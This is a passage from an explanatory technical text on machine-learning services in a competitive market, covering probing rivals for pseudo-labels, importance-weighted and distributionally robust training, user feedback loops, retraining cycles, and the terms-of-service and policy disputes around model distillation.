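| Partial knowledge | A group of services worth asking | More than half of the group are within r of the best model | The group | 2b²r² + 2ε |
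| Preference-aware | Each person's favourite service | Each service has the best model for the people who favour it | The person's favourite | ε |

In these formulas, b is the maximum length of a person's feature vector. The paper's proof gives 2b²r², but its summary table omits the factor of 2.

In the majority-good scenario, the median prediction stays close to the best model's. A model within r of the best one gives predictions within br of the best model's. If more than half of the predictions are in that range, the median must be too, however wrong the others are. For example, if five services predict 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 9 and 9, the median is 3.2 and the mean is 5.5. With only two services, the median is the average of their predictions, so it doesn't protect against a bad one.

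In the preference-aware scenario, no service needs to be good for everyone. Each specialist does at least as well on its own group as the best single model, so sending every question to the right specialist gives pseudo-labels with an average squared error of at most ε. The paper's table lists no requirement on the other services in this case, but under its definition every service starts from the best model for the people who favour it. A specialist that is still poorly trained would give worse pseudo-labels.

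For classification, Narang and colleagues take the median of the scores that each service gives each possible label. This requires access to those scores, but many services show only the final answer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4 limits the full-population risk of a probing learner once the market has settled. For squared error, with probability at least 1 − κ, the risk is at most a constant times

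((p + 1)/p) × ε + B + λ‖θ*‖² + ((p + 1)C/(pλ)) × √(log(1/κ)/n)

where θ* is the best model for the full population and C depends on the size of the features, the labels, θ* and the other services' starting parameters. Each term has a different source:

- **The limit of the model class.** No single model can do better than ε. The factor (p + 1)/p is large when p is small, because the learner then mostly fits its own users.
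- **Errors in the pseudo-labels.** B doesn't shrink with more probing, because asking the same services more questions doesn't make their answers more accurate.
- **Regularisation.** A larger λ pulls the model further from θ*.
- **Sampling error.** The stored examples are only a sample of the population. This term falls with the square root of n and also with a larger λ, so the choice of λ involves a trade-off.

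If λ = ε/‖θ*‖² and n is large enough, the last two terms are at most a multiple of ε. The limit is then a constant times ((p + 1)/p) × ε + B. The proof requires a number of probes that grows with 1/ε⁴, far more than the experiments needed.

Without probing, the risk can be arbitrarily large compared with ε, so a finite ceiling is a real improvement. But the constants matter. The appendix gives the explicit ceiling, apart from regularisation and sampling error, as

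6B + (4 + 2/p) × ε.

In the two-group market, learner 2 qualifies as a market leader with a risk of 10, so B = 10, and ε = 9. The theorem's upper bound on learner 1's risk is 141 at p = 0.4 and 96 even for very large p, but learner 1's risk without probing is only 90. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that probing helps in this market. It is informative only when the specialist's risk is much larger relative to ε, which requires a smaller niche.

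### Experiments with probing

Narang and colleagues tested probing on the census and MovieLens tasks that they had used to show specialisation, with five learners and a habit weight of 0.7. Only one learner probed. The table compares its performance over the full population with no probing and at the higher probing weights, up to 0.8 in the preference-aware case:

| Scenario | Census accuracy | MovieLens squared error |
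|---|---|---|
| Preference-aware | About 60% to 78% | About 6.2 to 3.5 |
| Market leader | About 55% to 75% | About 5.1 to 3.1 |
| Majority good | About 52% to 77% | About 4.7 to 3.1 |
| Model trained on everyone, for comparison | About 79% | About 2.95 |

The census test set is small enough that the differences between 75%, 77% and 78% could be due to chance, but gains of 18 to 25 points are too large for that. In the preference-aware census test, accuracy rose steadily with p, and even p = 0.2 gave a noticeable gain. The researchers did not test the partial-knowledge scenario separately.

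Very few probes were enough on the census task. With p at 0.5 or 1, the probing learner reached about 68% accuracy with 5 stored examples, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy varied less between runs as the number of examples grew. A few dozen examples were probably enough because the model is linear with only 16 features, and because another service's answers contain none of the randomness of real people's labels. A large language model would presumably need far more.

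Further tests varied the conditions:

- **Noisy routing.** The learner sometimes asked a randomly chosen service instead of the person's favourite. Performance changed only slightly, and probing still helped on the census and MovieLens tasks and on a third task, predicting whether Amazon reviews were positive.
- **Several probing learners.** When two learners probed at once, their census accuracy rose from about 60% to 78% and from about 66% to 79%. The other three learners changed little.
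- **Small neural networks.** The researchers replaced the linear models with networks that had one hidden layer of 64 units. Probing again moved the weak learner towards the accuracy of a network trained on everyone, over three runs.

The setup favours probing in two ways. Each simulated user's preferred service depended only on the user's features, so a learner that knew the rule could always work out which service to ask. And in the preference-aware tests, as Narang specifies in the dissertation, every service started from the best model for the users who preferred it. Real preferences may depend on things that no one records, and real services may be less well trained for the users who prefer them.

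The experiments also report only full-population performance. They don't show how much accuracy the probing learner lost on its own users.

### What probing costs the learner's own users

The two-group market shows how large this cost can be. Suppose learner 1 probes learner 2, using many stored examples and negligible regularisation. Its own users are 10% of the population and have a slope of 9. Every pseudo-label from learner 2 has a slope of −1 and carries a total weight of p. Learner 1's slope is the weighted average:

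θ = (0.1 × 9 + p × (−1)) / (0.1 + p) = (0.9 − p)/(0.1 + p).

| Probing weight p | Slope | Full-population risk | Loss on its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 81 |

Most of the benefit comes from a small amount of probing. Increasing p from 0 to 0.1 lowers the risk by 65 and raises the loss on learner 1's users by 25. Increasing p from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the risk by only 1 and raises their loss by another 17.

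Even at p = 0.9, learner 1's users would be worse off but would stay, because learner 2's loss on them is 100. Learner 1 would reach the lowest possible full-population risk, but the average loss across the whole market would rise from zero to 8.1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether learner 1 might one day have to serve everyone.

Raising the probing weight p above 0.9 increases the risk again, toward 10, as learner 1 becomes a copy of learner 2. The best weight is 0.9 here only because learner 2 gives everyone group 2's label, so the stored examples act like extra data from group 2 and restore the population's 10–90 mix. A learner couldn't find the best weight from its own records. It would have to try several weights and compare them on a random sample with true labels.

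Which learner to probe matters just as much. If learner 2 probed learner 1 with p = 0.9 instead, its slope would move from −1 to 4 and its full-population risk would rise from 10 to 25.

Preference-aware probing can't work in this market. To route a question to the right specialist, the learner has to infer the person's favourite service from the features, but the favourite depends on the person's group, which the features don't reveal.

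### Other limits of probing

Probing requires a representative sample of features. A streaming service may know every film's genre and cast, along with general data about people's ages and locations. For language models, Narang and colleagues suggest generating prompts or collecting them from public sites. But people who post on public forums may ask different questions than people who have never used an assistant would. If the prompts don't represent the population, the learner moves towards the wrong target, even if every answer is correct.

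Services can also share the same errors, especially if they trained on similar data or on each other's answers. A median only removes mistakes made by a minority of services. Suppose every rival in the running example misclassifies the same 30% of type B people. The pseudo-labels for those people are all wrong, so a learner trained on them would score perfectly against its stored answers but have a 30% error rate on type B, which only true labels can reveal.

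The theorem assumes that the learner collects all its answers once, at the start. This keeps the target fixed, but the answers go out of date if the population or the correct labels change. Continuous probing would keep them current, but each service would then train on answers from models that are changing in response. Narang and colleagues do not resolve this case and warn that it could cause instability similar to model collapse, in which models deteriorate after repeated training on generated data.

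Continuous probing can be stable. If both services in the two-group market started as specialists and kept probing each other with p = 0.9, their slopes would settle at about 0.82 and −0.09, with full-population risks of 9.7 and 9.0. Users' average loss would be 7.4, because the two services would be almost the same. This example has one parameter per service, and each group keeps using its own preferred service throughout, so it offers little guidance for larger markets where users switch.

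### When providers forbid it

A rival's terms of service may rule out probing. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on its outputs without prior permission, and that its commercial terms separately forbid using the service to build a competing product or train competing models. A learner that probed a direct competitor for labels would be doing what these terms prohibit, even if it asked only 100 questions.

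AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal and is common in many countries. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation can infringe copyright if AI outputs have no copyright protection. A provider can still close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, even if distillation breaks no law.

Governments now disagree about distillation. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls it a legitimate and widely used method, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. AsiaOne reports that US officials warned their Chinese counterparts in July 2026 that some collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against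 actual theft. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, considers the US position inconsistent because Washington treats American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use.

Even a learner that only compares models may attract suspicion. Cornelißen reports an anonymous post from November 2026 in which someone claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to disprove the accusation. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated benchmark tests had triggered the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when Cornelißen wrote about it.

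A learner's developer can ask other services for permission to train on their models' outputs, or probe only models whose licences already allow it. The second option limits the choice of services, and the permitted models may not be the ones with the most information about the users who stay away.

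## Training a model for the whole population

A learner that can estimate its full-population risk can also train to lower it. The most direct method is weighted training, in which the learner minimises an importance-weighted average of its users' losses instead of the unweighted average. This weighted average estimates full-population risk when selection is on features and overlap holds.

### When weights change the model

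Suppose that in the running example every type A person has the label 0 and every type B person has the label 10. The model must predict the same number for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. Unweighted training gives the average label among users, which is 1.43 because one user in seven is type B. The observed loss is 12.2 and the full-population loss is 44.9. With weights of 0.47 for type A and 4.2 for type B, training gives 6, the average label in the population. The full-population loss falls to 24, the lowest possible with a single number, but the observed loss rises to 33.1 because the loss for type A users goes from 2 to 36.

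If the model can give each type its own number, it gives 0 and 10 with or without weights. All users of a type have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the best number for that type.

Weights can change the model that training approaches in the limit only if the model class is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of labels at every x. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. If the class is well-specified, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss at each x separately, so they stay best however common each x is. If it is misspecified, avoiding errors at some values of x means making errors at others, and the weights determine which errors matter more.

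The rule goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which showed that unweighted maximum likelihood is the most precise of all weighted fits when the class is well-specified and the sample is large. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend this to finite samples in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, showing that, given enough data, no method of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. For misspecified classes, they prove that weighted maximum likelihood is the best method in certain worst cases, provided the weights have an upper limit.

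Unnecessary weighting makes the model less precise. Suppose both types have the same average label and equally variable labels, so the same prediction is right for everyone. The weighted and unweighted fits are then both correct on average, but weighting multiplies the fit's variance by 2.71.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified, which would make weights unnecessary for most of them. But they also cite a proof that unweighted training is suboptimal for some very flexible kernel methods, so flexibility alone doesn't make weights unnecessary. The rule also assumes covariate shift. In the two-group market every weight is 1, so weighted training leaves learner 1 at a slope of 9.

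### How large weights limit what a learner can learn

The figure of 2.71 is the second moment of the weights, E[r² | S = 1], which in the running example is 0.857 × 0.47² + 0.143 × 4.2². The number of users divided by the second moment is approximately the effective sample size. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the same quantity governs how well weighted training generalises. Take a model fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, known weights and m users. With probability at least 1 − δ,

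R ≤ R̂ + 2M log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2d log(1/δ)/m)

where R̂ is the weighted loss on the users, M is the largest weight and d is the second moment. With 4,200 users and δ = 5%, the two added terms come to 6.4 percentage points in the running example. If type B people chose the model only 1% of the time, d would be 22.1 and the margin for 4,200 users would be 19.5 points. A bound that used only the largest weight, 36.6, would give 69 points.

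The learner picks a model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model it might pick. For a finite set of models, this requirement adds the logarithm of the number of models to log(1/δ). With 1,000 candidates, the margin in the running example grows from 6.4 to 12.0 points.

Weights often have no upper limit, even when the two populations are almost the same. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. The weight grows forever in one tail, but almost nobody is there, and the second moment is only 1.0025. For such cases Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite second moment:

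R ≤ R̂ + 2^(5/4) × √d × ((p log(2em/p) + log(4/δ))/m)^(3/8)

The formula holds for all models in the class at once, and p measures how flexible the class is. Because the exponent is 3/8, halving the margin takes about 6.3 times as many users, instead of the usual four. The constants are also loose, and even with p = 2, the margin in the running example is 56 points. The formula is therefore useful for seeing which factors matter, but the margin is too wide to use as an error bar.

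If the second moment of the weights is infinite, weighted training can fail. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the training data had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the target population, and the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 records. When the ratio was 0.75, which makes the second moment finite, the model learned fairly quickly. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that grows with the second moment, so a better proof could not remove the dependence.

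### Bounds that use the distance between populations

Another family of bounds leaves the observed loss unweighted and adds a penalty for how different the populations are. The best-known one comes from Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For a yes-or-no task it has the form

R ≤ L + D + J.

L is the observed error. D is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the learner's class, between how often the two disagree among users and how often they disagree in the population. J is the lowest sum of observed and full-population error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

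Computing D requires no labels, but the resulting bound can be far above the true error. In the running example, two classifiers that differ only on type A disagree on 85.7% of users and 40% of the population, so D is 45.7 points. The bound is then at least 53.4%, although the true error is 19.6%.

J is a more serious problem because it depends on labels from the population. Suppose the services in the two-group market predict only whether y is positive or negative. Learner 1 is right for all its users, and they have the same features as everybody else, so L and D are both zero. But it is wrong for everyone in group 2, which is 90% of the population. J accounts for this entire 90% error rate, and learner 1 can't estimate J without labels from people who don't use it. Assuming that J is small means assuming that one model can serve both populations well.

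Ben-David et al. also show how to combine training data from two populations. The best balance depends on the divergence between them, the size of each sample and the flexibility of the model class. At that balance, the error bound is never looser than the bound for training on target data alone. A learner that has labels for a few hundred randomly sampled users therefore has good reason to train on them together with its own records.

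### Partial weighting

A learner can also compromise between full weights and no weights by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the single-number example, a power of ½ gives a prediction of 3.33. The full-population loss is 31.1 and the observed loss is 15.9, each between its values under full weights and no weights. A sample of 1,000 users has an effective size of 771, compared with 369 under full weights.

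The best power depends on the noise, the sample size and how badly the model is misspecified, none of which the learner knows exactly. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a linear model at each of 11 powers from 0 to 1 and average the fits instead of picking one power. They choose the averaging weights with a criterion that estimates the error in the target population. If the model is misspecified, the error of their average approaches that of the best possible average. If it is well-specified and the criterion penalises variance heavily enough, nearly all the averaging weight goes to fits that use little or no importance weighting.

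They tested the method on US birth records, predicting the birth weights of babies born in 2024 from labelled records of 2016. The table gives each method's squared error above that of whichever method did best in each of 1,000 runs, in ten-thousandths of a square kilogram:

| Labelled births | No weights | Full weights | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 142 | 103 |
| 100 | 26 | 35 | 22 |
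| 150 | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| 200 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and averaging did best. But the largest difference in the table is little more than 1% of the variance in birth weight, which is about 0.3 square kilograms. The study also concerns change over time, not users' choices, and its theory covers only linear models whose weights have an upper limit.

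Liu and colleagues, who place no upper limit on their estimated weights, calculate that weighted training with n labelled records needs about n^(1 + 1/(2s)) unlabelled records from each population to learn nearly as fast as it would with the true weights. Here s measures how smooth the relative ratio is. For the roughest ratio their theory allows, s is ½, and training with 1,000 labelled records needs about a million unlabelled ones. At s = 1 the number is about 32,000. These figures ignore constants and assume that every moment of the weights is finite. The theory also requires the true prediction function to lie within the model class, so it does not cover misspecified models, which need weights most.

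### Weights in deep networks

A large enough neural network can fit every training record perfectly. The weighted loss is then zero whatever the weights are, so the weights no longer determine which of the many perfect fits the network reaches. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights changed the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored part of the effect.

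A network can fit its training records perfectly and still be worse for some people than for others. In the running example, the network would have trained on only 600 type B people, and its error on new type B people could be much higher than on new type A people. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that large networks have this problem even when training targets the group with the highest loss, because every group's training loss goes to zero. Stronger regularisation or earlier stopping made such training work.

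More recent methods adapt only a small part of a trained network. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that predicts a label for a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation with four groups, two groups made up 90% of the labelled rows, but all four were equally common in the test data. Accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% for the worst group.

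Kim and colleagues adjusted 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, which control the model's attention to each labelled row. They trained these parameters to improve performance on the worst group, using groups inferred by clustering the training data. For people in the small groups, the median share of attention on rows from their own group rose from 23% to 56%. On five public benchmarks, the method had higher average worst-group accuracy than both the original model and other robust methods that don't need recorded groups.

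### Training for the worst mixture of users

Kim and colleagues' method is a form of distributionally robust training, which minimises the loss on the worst of a set of plausible mixtures of people, whereas weighted training uses one particular mixture. If the set contains every mixture of type A and type B, the answer in the single-number example is 5, where both types have a loss of 25. The full-population loss is also 25, only slightly above the minimum of 24, although the learner never used the population's shares.

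Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version for services that don't record groups at all. It minimises the highest value of

E[v × ℓ | S = 1]

over all non-negative weights v that average 1 and for which the average of (v − 1)² is at most c. This limit is a chi-square divergence, and it caps the second moment of v at 1 + c. In the running example the true importance weights have a second moment of 2.71, so c = 1.71 is enough to include the real population among the mixtures. Training with that limit again gives 5. A limit of 0.5 is too small and gives 3.9.

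The worst-case loss has an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

minimum over η of: η + C × √(E[max(ℓ − η, 0)² | S = 1])

where C is a constant that grows with c. Users whose loss is below the threshold η have no influence, and those above it count by the square of the excess. In practice the learner can fix η, train a network on the squared excess by ordinary gradient descent, and try several thresholds.

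The robust loss is guaranteed to be at least as high as the loss of every group above a minimum size. If the smallest group makes up a share α of current users, Hashimoto and colleagues set the divergence limit c to (1/α − 1)², which is 36 for a group that is one user in seven. For groups smaller than half the users, a lower limit of 1/α − 1, or 6 here, gives the same guarantee with less pessimism, because the divergence between such a group and the whole sample never exceeds it.

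### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues designed this method for a single service whose users stay or quit. In each round, the number of users from group k is

users in the last round × ν(loss of group k) + new arrivals

where ν, the share who stay, falls as the loss rises. The service then retrains on whoever is there. A group with a high loss shrinks, so it has less influence on the next model, and its loss rises further. They call this disparity amplification.

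A disparity can develop even when two groups start out equal. Suppose one group has the label −1 and the other has the label 1, the service predicts a single number, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). With equal groups, the prediction is 0 and both have a loss of 1. Now suppose one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other is 1% below. The prediction moves 0.01 toward the larger group's label, and after one round the imbalance is about 1.1%. It keeps growing until the service predicts the larger group's label. Equality is therefore an unstable fixed point in this example. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for this instability, which is roughly that helping one group hurts the other a lot and users react strongly to losses.

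Robust training can keep each group's share of users from falling below an assumed minimum by keeping every group's loss low enough. This has been proved for cases where the robust loss stays below a threshold in each round. The threshold depends on how users react and how many new ones arrive, which operators of real services seldom know.

One test of robust training was a simulation in which two groups of equal size arrived each round and a linear classifier could serve both well. With ordinary training, accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With robust training, accuracy stayed at about 80%. When a group made up only 1% of the data, accuracy on that group was still about 75%.

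The other test used an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. The researchers trained ten systems, using ordinary and robust training on five mixtures of the two dialects. They paid 1,000 online workers to copy ten tweets each using one system, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. They used these answers to simulate how the user base would develop. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, and lowered both slightly for Standard-American English.

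This is evidence that robust training can help real people, but the feedback loop was simulated. The workers were copying tweets the researchers had assigned, not writing in their own dialect, and they may not have acted on their stated intention to continue. Their comments suggest they valued correct slang more than correct common words, so part of the gain may come from a difference between the training loss and what users care about.

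Robust training also gives extra influence to mislabelled records and malicious data, because their losses are high and the method can't distinguish them from a small, badly served group. When losses are 0 or 1, the worst mixture may consist entirely of errors, which makes the guarantee very loose.

### People who never appear

Robust training can't protect people who are completely absent from the data, because it only reweights observed users. If no type B person used the service in the single-number example, robust training would give 0 for any value of c. The observed loss would be 0, but the full-population loss would be 60. Learner 1 in the two-group market has the same problem.

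Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this by assuming that new users from every group arrive in each round and try the service before deciding whether to stay. This assumption is plausible for a service without competitors. In a market with several services, people may go straight to the one that suits them, and the learner then has to train on labels from outside or on another service's answers.

### Retraining changes who comes

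Importance weights are based on who chose the current model, so they can be wrong once the learner replaces it. If the learner in the single-number example changes its prediction from 1.43 to 6, type A's loss rises from 2 to 36 and type B's falls from 73 to 16. If type A people now choose the service with probability 0.1 and type B people with probability 0.9, retraining with the old weights gives a prediction of 9.9, and the full-population loss rises from 24 to 39. Retraining with new weights of 5.8 for type A and 0.64 for type B gives a prediction of 6 again.

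Old weights also make audits inaccurate. In the running example, the learner cut its error on type B to 20%, and 40% of type B people chose it. Its full-population error fell to 13.6%, but an audit with the old weights would give 17.7%. With new weights, the estimate is correct, and it is more precise because the second moment of the weights falls from 2.71 to 1.17. Serving a neglected group better can therefore make the next round of training and testing easier.

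A learner can organise retraining as a cycle:

1. Keep the current model unchanged until users have had time to react to it, and then collect records from the people who use it.
2. Draw a new sample of population features, estimate the weights again, and check overlap and the second moment.
3. Train several candidates, such as an unweighted model, a partly weighted one, a fully weighted one and a robust one.
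4. Choose between them by their weighted loss on held-out users.
5. Measure the chosen model's risk on a new random sample of people with true labels, which played no part in training or choosing.
6. Deploy the model if it passes, and return to the first step.

### When to stop

The learner can stop retraining when three conditions hold:

- **The risk is acceptable.** The upper end of the confidence interval for full-population risk is below a limit that the learner set in advance.
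- **The risk has stopped changing.** The confidence interval for the difference between the new model and the previous one lies entirely within a chosen tolerance, such as 3 points either way.
- **The users have stopped changing.** The mix of users and the second moment of the weights are about the same as before the last deployment.

Checking the difference between two models requires few true labels, because the learner needs them only where the models' predictions differ. If the models disagree on 5% of people, a random sample of 1,000 requires about 50 labels and gives a margin of error of at most about 1.4 points. The tolerance has to be larger than this margin, or even two equally good models would fail.

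Repeated testing calls for stricter intervals. If a model's risk is just above the limit in each of ten rounds and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 40%. Reducing the chance per test to 0.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%.

A learner without outside labels could use Hou and Xia's test, which uses labels only from a source population to check whether a prediction function matches the true average label throughout a target population. The test relies on covariate shift, and Hou and Xia designed it for two fixed populations, not for users who react to the model, so passing it is weaker evidence than a low risk on randomly chosen people.

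The condition on the level of risk is necessary because a market can be stable and still have a large gap. In the two-group market, the two specialists keep the same models and users in every round, so they would pass both tests for change, but learner 1's full-population risk stays at 90. If the risk is stable but too high, the learner should change its data or features instead of repeating the same training.
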